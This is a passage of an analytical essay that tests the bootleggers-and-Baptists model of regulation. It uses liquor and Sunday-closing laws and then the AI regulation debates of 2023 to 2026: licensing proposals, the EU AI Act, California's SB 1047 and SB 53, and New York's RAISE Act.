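But the liquor money was not assigned at random. A court challenge is more worth paying for when a petition has barely enough signatures than when it has thousands to spare, so the stores had reason to spend mainly against weak petitions. If they did, their money would look more effective than it was, because many of those petitions might have failed anyway. The same doubt applies to the two attempts in Sharp County. The organisers may have collected more valid signatures the second time, and the stores may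 have stayed out because they expected to lose.

The churches also changed tactics between those two attempts. In 2012 they had less money and spent none of it on lawyers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of losing an ally from the effect of a poor strategy.

Geography might help with the problem that liquor stores choose which petitions to fight. Horpedahl notes that some dry counties are surrounded by other dry counties, so no liquor store is close enough to care much about the result. In those counties, the absence of liquor money doesn't depend on a petition's chances. If petitions succeeded there more often than in otherwise similar counties with stores across the border, the evidence that money mattered would be much stronger.

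The study also can't establish how much the churches contributed, because Arkansas has no clear cases in which the stores fought alone. About 39% of Arkansans are Baptists, so a search of local papers will probably find religious opposition to alcohol. The stores also relied mainly on a lawsuit about signatures, where moral arguments are of little use. In Yandle's theory, a campaign needs both groups, but much of the Arkansas record would look the same if it needed only money for lawyers.

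All of these campaigns defended an existing ban. Blocking a petition is probably easier than persuading a legislature to pass a new rule, so the Arkansas results are better evidence of how rules stay in place than of how they are adopted.

### Did Sunday closing protect anyone's profits?

Laws against Sunday trading, known in America as blue laws, allow a different kind of test. If sellers defend a rule because it protects their income, they should lose income when it is repealed. Connecticut ended its ban on Sunday alcohol sales in May 2012, despite objections from its liquor-store association. It had warned that stores would have to pay to open an extra day while customers bought their beer at supermarkets, and that some stores would close.

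*In Cervisia Veritas* (Connolly, Graziano and colleagues, 2023) compared shops in Connecticut with shops in 24 control states that had allowed Sunday sales throughout. It tracked their survival, employment and sales for six years before and after the repeal. This design assumes that, without the repeal, Connecticut's shops would have followed the same trends as the others, and the two groups moved together before it.

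Beer sales rose at first in both supermarkets and liquor stores, but the increase disappeared by the seventh week. Connolly and colleagues found no significant long-run harm to the average liquor store. They found some evidence that employment and sales at chain liquor stores were about 30% lower than expected four years later, but no such drop at independent stores, whose survival had been the main worry.

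So the association's forecast was wrong, at least for the typical store. Connolly and colleagues didn't measure profit, though, so the result is less damaging to Yandle's model than it looks. A store that sells the same amount over seven days as it used to over six may well earn less, and its owner has lost a day off. Still, firms can misjudge or exaggerate what a rule is worth to them, so their lobbying is evidence of what they expect to gain, not necessarily of what they would gain.

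Price and Yandle (1987), in *Labor markets and sunday closing laws*, used social and economic data to predict which states had Sunday-closing laws in 1970 and 1984. States with more union members were more likely to have them, and states with more women in paid work were less likely. Between the two dates, the influence of unions declined and that of women's employment grew. Perhaps unions valued a shared day off and working women needed to shop on Sundays. These results fit Yandle's expectation that social change can undermine a rule, but correlations across states can't show who lobbied for what.

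Religious belief explains a good deal about Sunday closing laws and liquor bans, even without a profit motive. Moorhouse (1984), in *Is Tullock correct about Sunday closing laws?*, found that Sunday closing reduced the number of food stores in a market, which could benefit the stores that remained. But Moorhouse suggested that religious people, not shopkeepers seeking higher margins, may have been the main force behind the laws. According to Wikisum's *Frendreis and Tatalovich*, a graduate student's summary of a 2010 article on the American counties that still banned liquor, those counties had many evangelical Protestants and few Catholics. Liquor stores may have paid to defend some of those bans, but the pattern can be explained without such payments.

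Sunday-closing laws have lasted. Indiana legalised Sunday alcohol sales only in 2018 (Center for Business and Economic Research, *Legislature Gets an "A" on Sunday Sales*, 2018). It is less clear whether the laws outlasted the reasons for them. A chapter published by the Center for Growth and Opportunity cites Lovenheim and Steefel's finding that fatal road accidents changed little in states that repealed their bans. The chapter treats this as a sign that commercial interests were keeping an ineffective law in place.

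But road safety was only one reason for Sunday closing. MIT News (2008) reports that the economists Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman found that repeal reduced church attendance and donations and led to more drinking and drug use among people who had been religious. Churches therefore still had reason to support Sunday closing as a way to keep people in church and away from drink. They also stood to lose some donations, which makes the division between moral and financial supporters less clear.

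### Can anything count against the model?

Almost any rule makes somebody better off, so anyone looking for a bootlegger can nearly always find one. Supporters of the model have encouraged the worry that it can be made to fit almost any rule. Yandle wrote in 1999 that such coalitions are "everywhere", and Dudley calls the phenomenon universal. In the volume edited by Boudreaux and Meiners, McKenzie remembers people at Clemson asking what was wrong with the argument, because it seemed "too neat and settled".

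That volume also has a chapter by Sean Mulholland on the American rule requiring new cars to have tyre-pressure warning systems. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader had pressed for the systems on safety grounds, and the companies that made them stood to sell many more. But any rule that requires a device benefits its makers, so their gain doesn't show that the rule would have failed without their support.

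The labels are flexible in other ways too. McKenzie jokes that there are bootleggers and Baptists on both sides of the minimum wage debate. If so, their presence can't explain which side wins. In his 1999 article, Yandle called the European Union a bootlegger because it opposed a carbon-trading scheme that would have made it cheaper for the United States to cut emissions.

The strongest version of the theory probably has counterexamples. In their 2014 book, Smith and Yandle compare moral appeals that have no hidden financial beneficiaries to "a sailboat without a breeze". Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, answers with laws against price gouging, which forbid sellers from raising prices sharply after a natural disaster. Local merchants might like a law that keeps outside sellers away, but it also holds down their own prices, so Lee thinks they would expect to lose overall.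 Politicians pass these laws anyway because voters are furious with price gougers, and they don't need an organised group of advocates to do so.

Lee argues from incentives and doesn't present lobbying records, so there could still be a hidden beneficiary. But Lee's example is consistent with a more modest claim, which evidence could still disprove, that a firm that profits from a rule makes it more likely to be adopted and shapes its details.

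To test the modest claim fairly, an observer should work out from costs and prices which firm would gain from a bill before looking at what the firm did. The model does badly if that firm stays neutral or opposes the bill, if similar bills pass just as often without the firm's help, or if a bill passes after amendments remove the firm's advantage. The model is wrong about durability if rules that benefit no particular firm last as long as rules that do.

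### The five checks

The following checks turn the modest claim into questions about a single dispute. They work equally well for a campaign against a rule if "the rule" means the outcome the campaign wants.

1. **A sincere group demands the rule in public.** The best evidence is that the group held its position before any firm supported it, or has kept to it at some cost. A committee that a firm set up for the purpose doesn't count, but an existing group that accepts a firm's donations still can.

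2. **An identifiable firm gains on balance from that text.** The gain has to exceed the firm's own costs of compliance, and it has to come from the actual wording, since another version of the same bill might hurt the firm. A general statement that "industry benefits" is not enough.

3. **The firm supports the rule with money, lobbying or drafting.** A friendly remark by an executive is weak evidence, since it costs nothing. Donations to advocates count, but because subsidies of this kind can hide rent-seeking, as Shogren showed, finding no trace of support doesn't settle the question.

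4. **The rule does better with both groups than with advocates alone.** This is the hardest check, because it needs a comparison: similar bills with and without the firm's support, or one bill before and after the firm changed sides. Even then, the firm may simply have joined when the bill was already likely to pass. A dispute that fails this check can still contain a coalition, but one that made no visible difference.

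5. **The details follow the firm's gain.** Arkansas's dry counties ban the sale of alcohol, so their residents can still buy it from the stores across the county line. A provision that serves the advocates' purpose and the firm's equally well can't show which of them shaped it. More telling would be a provision that helps the firm and does nothing for the stated purpose, such as an exemption for the firm's existing products when they are as dangerous as the new ones.

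## Did such a coalition shape the first AI rules of 2023 and 2024?

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which used Yandle's model to attack the campaign for AI regulation (Andreessen 2023). His Baptists were people who sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI sellers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He went further than Yandle by claiming that the bootleggers win. Yandle argued only that lasting rules tend to have both kinds of supporter.

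Andreessen's evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. In his account, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. Dodd-Frank may not have caused that growth, however, and it put its heaviest duties on the largest banks. The near-disappearance of new American banks after 2010 would be better evidence, since established banks gain when nobody enters the market. But Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* that at least three-quarters of that decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because of low interest rates and weak demand.

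Andreessen also wrote that anyone who earns a salary or a grant for fostering panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. This stretches the term too far, because a safety researcher's salary rarely depends on whether a licensing law passes, while a closed developer's profits might. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of its links for this claim and found that it led to researchers already employed at Stanford, who had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

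Andreessen had money at stake too. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (known as a16z), invests in AI start-ups, and he wanted no regulatory barriers to open source. Confino (2023) pointed out in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* that he also sat on Meta's board. When Confino asked which "big companies" wanted a cartel, a spokesperson for a16z declined to give examples. The firm's interests were mixed, since TechCrunch had reported in April that a16z was among the buyers of OpenAI shares. In his essay, Andreessen conceded that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer.

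### Who asked for licences?

Of the proposals, licensing best fitted Andreessen's charge. Three weeks before the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts.

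Altman asked Congress to regulate smaller developers less strictly. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a law should not stop small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Both times he added that smaller developers might still need some rules, and he told Welch that even a smaller model can cause great harm.

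Altman's assurance protected only small open models, because the threshold he proposed separated large models from small ones, whether open or closed. He said the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest way to set the threshold, but he preferred to base it on what a model could do, such as helping to create new biological agents. In 2023, a threshold at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, would have exempted the open models of the day. Once open models reached that level, their developers would also have needed licences, and they might have been unable to meet conditions that assume a developer controls every copy of its model.

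One of Altman's answers supports Andreessen's suspicion. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control AI. Altman saw danger but also a benefit, because the government would have fewer companies to watch closely. He added that there had to be enough companies to give consumers a choice.

Supporters of regulation raised the risk of capture at the same hearing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wanted safety reviews like those for new drugs, warned that heavy regulatory burdens could keep out small companies while achieving nothing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said rules can help "the big guys to get bigger". The established companies disagreed with each other. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

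Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published its own plan nine days later in *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023). GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* lists licensing for powerful foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, among the plan's main points. Microsoft also proposed licences for the data centres that run these models. The data-centre requirement would have favoured Microsoft more clearly than anything Altman proposed, because Microsoft owns many data centres, while a start-up running downloaded weights on its own machines would not have a licensed one. But the requirement also served a safety purpose, because secure data centres make it harder to steal a dangerous model.

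### What the senators wrote

In September 2023 Senator Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, announced a framework for an AI law. It would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting.

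A company looking for protection would not have welcomed other parts of the framework. The senators wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm, and wanted developers to disclose essential information about their training data. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's data secret, as Marcus complained at the hearing. The senators also asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent capture of the new regulator.

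The framework did not exempt small or open-source developers, although Altman had asked Congress to give them leeway. The omission might have helped OpenAI commercially, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI shaped the text.

Licensing also had supporters who didn't sell AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that its executive director, testifying to the House in June, suggested a new agency to license AI software. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (October 2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, urged Congress to pass the framework and quoted praise from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. But the group wanted more than the companies had asked for. It proposed that a developer whose model caused more than $100 million in damage should pay even if it had not been careless. It also wanted a fast-track exemption for models that clearly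 posed no catastrophic risk.

### Did safety groups and companies work together?

Safety advocates had called for new AI regulators before Altman testified. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for them and for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to want the pause.

The two sides cooperated in public. At the end of May, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no rule. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Some of the colleagues worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and others at research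 groups concerned with catastrophic risk.

So employees of companies that were likely bootleggers helped develop the argument for a licence, which is closer cooperation than in the Sunday-closing story. But none of these documents shows that a company paid a safety group to campaign for licensing, or that the two sides drafted the senators' framework together.

### The letter to Meta

On the day Andreessen's essay appeared, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's LLaMA model. Meta had offered it to approved researchers in February, and within days the whole model was available on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

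In the letter, which Senator Hawley's office (2023) published, the senators compared Meta unfavourably with OpenAI. ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, whereas LLaMA wrote it. OpenAI had also published much more about its safety testing. The senators thought that, at least for now, developers of closed models could respond to abuse more effectively. However, they acknowledged that people had misused ChatGPT too, and that open-source AI could help prevent a few corporations from dominating the field.

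Experts told VentureBeat that the Senate letter to Meta threatened open-source AI. One of them, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, called it a "nasty gram" and said that some sellers of proprietary software would rather see open-source competition go away. His comments also appear in the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. He may be right about those sellers, but nothing in the letter suggests that any of them asked for it. The senators asked Meta about risk assessment and proposed no rule, so there is no bill to test with the five checks.

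If the senators hoped to discourage Meta, they failed. VentureBeat soon reported that the company was moving towards a commercial version, and in July Meta released the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most businesses to use it.

### Europe's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act is a better place to look for an alliance in favour of open models. The European Commission's 2021 draft mainly regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular, the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of foundation models. Parliament's text exempted some open-source components but not open-source foundation models.

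Closed developers also wanted lighter rules. Eight days after asking the Senate for licences, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he soon retreated from the remark. In June TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before, in which the company argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves. In both cases OpenAI sought relief for itself and did not ask for limits on open models. Its conduct still fits Yandle's point that firms care about the details of regulation, since it supported regulation in Washington and resisted a particular version in Europe.

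In July 2023 a group that included Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and EleutherAI published a joint paper on the EU's AI Act, asking for clearer protection for open-source development and for duties that smaller developers could meet. Creative Commons and EleutherAI are non-profits, but Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which was promoting a licensing regime for AI in Washington at the time.

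Mistral, a French start-up that had released its first open-weight model in September, had a more direct interest. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products rather than the models inside them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and held shares in it. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties. The French position was close to what Mistral lobbied for, though France also had its own reason to want a national AI champion. A few days after negotiators reached a deal in December, Mistral announced a funding round led by a16z.

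The final Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, rather than the codes of conduct alone that France had sought, with a limited exemption for open models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. An exempt developer does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and one based outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

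The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, used nearly four times that much training computation. Developers that charge for a model don't qualify for the exemption either. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also rule out licences that set extra conditions for companies above a certain number of users, as Llama's does.

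Mistral soon had less use for the exemption. In February 2024 it released Mistral Large, its best model, without publishing the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. The exemption doesn't cover that model, so Mistral benefited more from the general weakening of duties for models below the systemic-risk threshold.

### The Commerce Department's inquiry

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in early 2024 and received more than 300. This was an excellent opportunity for any closed developer that wanted limits on open weights to ask for them.

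OpenAI didn't ask the NTIA to restrict open weights. It said that open-weight releases and access through its own service were both ways to achieve beneficial AI, and that the best American AI industry would include both. It also described its caution about releasing weights, which it had delayed for GPT-2 in 2019 and withheld for later models. In a post published that March, Anthropic argued for outside testing of the most powerful models. A testing requirement could burden open developers more than closed ones, because a tester has to consider what people could do after removing a model's safeguards. But arguing for testing is much less than asking for restrictions on open weights.

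Meta argued that open releases help innovation, competition and safety. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, were part of a coalition that also urged the department to protect openness. So the side that opposed restrictions included both principled supporters and a large company that expected to gain.

The NTIA's July 2024 report compared open-weight models with closed models and older technologies such as internet search, to identify the extra risk that releasing weights creates. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed thresholds and act if the risks became serious enough.

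The agency's head, Alan Davidson, had been an executive at Mozilla. His background in open-source advocacy shows sympathy with one side but doesn't show that anyone profited, so it is weak evidence of capture. The recommendation also follows from the evidence the report describes, and it left restrictions possible, which Meta had no reason to want.

### How the alliances do on the five checks

Two of the alliances in the table campaigned for lighter rules or none.

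| Check | American licences | Europe's open-source exemption | No American limits on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere public demand | Yes, from safety groups and some researchers | Yes, from non-profits that support open-source work | Yes, from civil-liberties and open-source groups |
| A firm that gains | OpenAI and Microsoft probably, though lawsuits and disclosure could have cost them more | Mistral and Hugging Face, modestly | Meta, and companies that use or host open models |
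| Money, lobbying or drafting | Testimony, a published plan and co-written research | Lobbying by Mistral and joint proposals | Formal comments |
| Better result with both groups | No, licensing failed | Perhaps, since the exemption grew after Mistral and France intervened | Unknown, for lack of a comparison |
| Details that follow the gain | Weak in the senators' text, stronger in Microsoft's plan | Partly, but the largest models and paid models lost out | Weak, since the NTIA left restrictions possible |
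| Position in late 2026 | Never enacted | In force | The report bound nobody, and Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025 |

OpenAI didn't ask the NTIA for limits on open weights, so a coalition of closed developers and safety groups seeking those limits through the agency would fail the third check.

Europe comes closest to offering a before-and-after comparison. The final Act included an exemption for open foundation models that was absent from Parliament's June 2023 text, and the change came after Mistral and France intervened. But open-source groups and other governments were also pressing for changes during those months, and the duties themselves had changed, so the comparison can't isolate Mistral's influence.

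The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Yandle treats this kind of delay for existing products as a sign of industry influence. The delay helps both open and closed developers, so it is weak evidence about the conflict between them.

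### Why did licensing fail?

Licensing had moral advocates and two large companies that might profit, yet it never became a bill. Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted. That failure counts against Andreessen's claim that the bootleggers win. It counts less against Yandle's theory, which doesn't predict that every such coalition will succeed.

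Part of the explanation is that people who agreed on the principle disagreed about the rule. At the Senate hearing on the framework, the witnesses called it a good start but wanted more, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. Senator Mazie Hirono had said in May that she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that could regulate something so vast. In 2024 another group of senators, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, proposed a narrower plan. It covered only the largest models and only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Reed's office.

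The companies also spent little on their support. Testifying is inexpensive, and OpenAI spent only about $260,000 on federal lobbying in all of 2023, according to MIT Technology Review. That is a small sum for a company supposedly seeking a cartel, although Shogren's work on hidden subsidies is a reason not to treat lobbying totals as a full measure of a company's effort. IBM opposed a new agency, and Meta and a16z had reasons to resist any licence that might reach open models. Supporters of licences also had a harder task than the Arkansas liquor stores, because they needed Congress to create a new system.

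OpenAI may have had little to gain from licensing in 2023, when no open model matched GPT-4. But if it had wanted licences mainly for protection from open competitors, its support should have grown as those competitors improved. Instead, Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that by May 2025 Altman and Smith were asking senators for a hands-off approach. Fortune (2025) described Altman's concern that ill-considered regulation would slow American AI. The Washington Post reported that he thought requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then DeepSeek had released strong open-weight models, so licensing would have been worth more to OpenAI as protection than when Altman first asked for it. The new administration's hostility to AI regulation may explain the change, since a company gains little by lobbying for a rule it doesn't expect the government to adopt.

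## Who backed and who fought the state bills on frontier AI?

Congress never turned licensing into a bill, but in August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill is the hardest test of the claim that safety advocates serve closed developers, because OpenAI and Google opposed it even though it put heavier burdens on open-weight developers than on closed ones.

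SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the bill that followed it, developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training, assess the model before releasing it, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. If a model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

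### Shutdown and modified copies

SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The first version defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy and derivative of the model on all computers in a person's "custody, control, or possession". Critics took this to include strangers' computers, which would have made releasing weights impossible. Wiener then narrowed the duty to copies the developer controls, so an open-weight developer could have complied.

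The other difficulty was that the original developer had to guard against harm from copies that other people had modified. Under the August 2024 amendments, anyone who spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) took over that responsibility. But removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have been responsible for the changes that worried safety advocates most. A closed developer is also responsible for modified versions, but it can see them and switch them off.

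Supporters had a safety reason for this. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous sources on the bill's side, gives the example of terrorists who fine-tune a Meta model. The terrorists would be unlikely to comply with Californian regulations, so the law has to apply to Meta. The provision suited safety advocates and closed developers equally well, so it is not evidence either way under the fifth check. The amendments are better evidence because they made the bill easier on open-weight developers.

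### The two sides

The Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive non-profit Economic Security Project Action sponsored the bill. It included Economic Security Project Action's proposal for a public computing cluster for researchers. The cluster would make AI research cheaper for people outside the large companies, so a firm seeking protection from competition had no reason to ask for it.

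Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI would have had the same duties as its competitors. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also supported it. According to Astral Codex Ten, SAG-AFTRA's letter suggested that the union was mainly worried about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. That is an economic motive, but the bill did not protect actors' work.

In July Anthropic said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. It asked him to drop a proposed new agency and to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred, and he accepted much of this. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was "substantially improved" and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Alexander counts the letter as support, but it was cautious and came late.

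OpenAI told Wiener that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases. Yew and Judge (2025) record in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill's text. Andreessen's firm a16z campaigned against the bill, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter from founders.

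The opponents also had principled allies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the shutdown duty would devastate open-source AI, though by then the duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Nancy Pelosi cited Li in her statement against the bill. Neither the article nor the statement mentioned that Li had founded a start-up with money from a16z. Li may well have believed her argument, but the combination of an academic critic, an investor with money at stake and a public campaign looks more like Yandle's coalition than anything among the bill's supporters.

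The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Alexander doubts that anyone really holds this view, and suspects that Newsom was repaying wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help him survive the 2021 recall vote. This is a guess based on circumstantial evidence, and Alexander admits he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared about the bill.

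### Would it have helped the firms that fought it?

Many opponents called SB 1047 a disguised attempt at regulatory capture by large AI companies. Supporters replied that three of the largest were fighting it. The companies' opposition is strong evidence about who wanted the bill but weaker evidence about who would have gained from it, because firms can misjudge their interests, as Connecticut's liquor stores apparently did.

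Closed developers also seem to have had little to gain from raising their rivals' costs. Even Meta's largest open model of 2024 took less than half the computation at which SB 1047 began to apply, so the bill would not have restricted any open model then on the market. OpenAI could not have raised its prices, but it would have had to pay for audits and face penalties on its next large model. Start-ups below the $100 million threshold would have paid nothing, so the bill would not have kept them out of the market either.

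OpenAI's opposition may mean that the bootleggers-and-Baptists model fails here, since the leading closed developers tried to defeat a safety rule that had sincere advocates and was harder on open developers. Another explanation is that firms welcome licences and oppose liability. A licence keeps newcomers out and lets its holder cite official approval after an accident, while liability exposes the firm to a loss of unknown size. OpenAI's conduct fits this explanation at first sight, since it asked the Senate for licences in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 a year later.

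The second reading has two problems. SB 1047 was more than a liability bill, since its audits and its ban on unreasonably risky releases resembled the safety tests and independent audits that Sam Altman had requested. By May 2025, Altman had also turned against requiring government approval before release, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting preference for licensing. The first reading is better supported, at least against Andreessen's version of the model. Yandle's more careful version is still consistent with the evidence, but only because it predicts that firms won't support a rule that gains them nothing.

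### SB 53, the milder successor

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models, with Li as one of its three leaders. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, partly on the group's report. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Smaller frontier developers publish a much simpler report, but they too must report serious incidents to the state.

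The law is also easier on open weights. It has no shutdown duty, and it requires developers to describe their security practices only for unreleased weights. A developer must file the same reports whether it publishes weights or sells access to them. The law therefore gives a closed developer almost no advantage over an open one of the same size.

Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. More than 50 organisations registered in support, including trade unions and many safety groups, but Anthropic was the only leading frontier developer among them. In its letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted at length, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It added that without the law, companies might be tempted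 to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

This is close to Yandle's example of a factory that already owns the filter. Anthropic would pay little to comply, and the law would stop a competitor from saving money by doing less. But Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices, so the law would hardly have raised their costs. In the letter, Anthropic also gives a good public reason for a rule, which is that a company acting alone may not be able to afford caution.

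The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, criticized the bill in a letter and objected to its revenue threshold. They said, as they had about SB 1047, that small developers could build dangerous models too, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. So trade associations of large companies did share Newsom's objection to SB 1047. The change they wanted would have extended the law's heavier duties to smaller competitors, which is what the bootleggers-and-Baptists model predicts large firms will want. It may equally have been a convenient argument against a bill they disliked for other reasons, since they also complained in the letter about fines, deadlines and trade secrets. They also wanted to free developers from responsibility for models that outsiders had substantially modified, which would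 mostly help open-weight developers.

Legislators weakened the bill considerably to meet such objections:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They replaced the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered with an annual report of recommendations.
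- They withdrew whistleblower protection from contractors, including outside testers.
- They let developers send summaries of the risks of internal models to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.

Most of these changes helped every large developer. The higher revenue threshold helped Anthropic's smaller competitors, so it counts against the idea that Anthropic used the bill to burden them.

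SB 1047 and SB 53 come close to the comparison that the fourth check requires. They had the same author and several of the same advocates, but only SB 53, which had the full support of Anthropic, a frontier developer, became law. SB 53 was also far milder and followed the governor's own working group, and either of these could explain why he signed it, even without Anthropic's support.

### New York and the bills of 2026

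New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the California law. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the final version, which takes effect in January 2027.

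Legislators in other states also took up frontier safety bills, including SB 315 in Illinois. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* cites an Axios report that Trump officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. It had opposed SB 1047 partly because it preferred federal regulation, so the call was not a complete reversal.

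### Are auditors the new bootleggers?

Two other California bills concern the people who check AI companies. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety work. The original version also gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly backed both bills in 2026.

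The original SB 813 is the best evidence that firms like licences and dislike liability, because it offered a kind of licence that gave them a legal defence against liability. Support for a version without that defence would be much weaker evidence.

Auditors would gain from any law that requires audits, just as the makers of tyre-pressure sensors gained from the rule that required those. Large developers could also easily afford an audit. If one cost $2 million, a hypothetical figure, that would be at most 0.4% of revenue for a company above SB 53's threshold. Mandatory audits could therefore suit both auditors and established developers, but they would be expensive for a small company with a powerful model.

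There is little sign so far that auditors have had much influence. Legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53, which an effective auditors' lobby would have prevented. The idea of private oversight also came partly from the companies that auditors would oversee. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a global market of private regulators for AI. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

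Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, sponsored SB 1047 while holding a stake in Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Opponents said he would profit from the bill. He gave up the stake, which Astral Codex Ten values at about $20 million. Under the first check, giving up that much money for a position is good evidence of sincerity.

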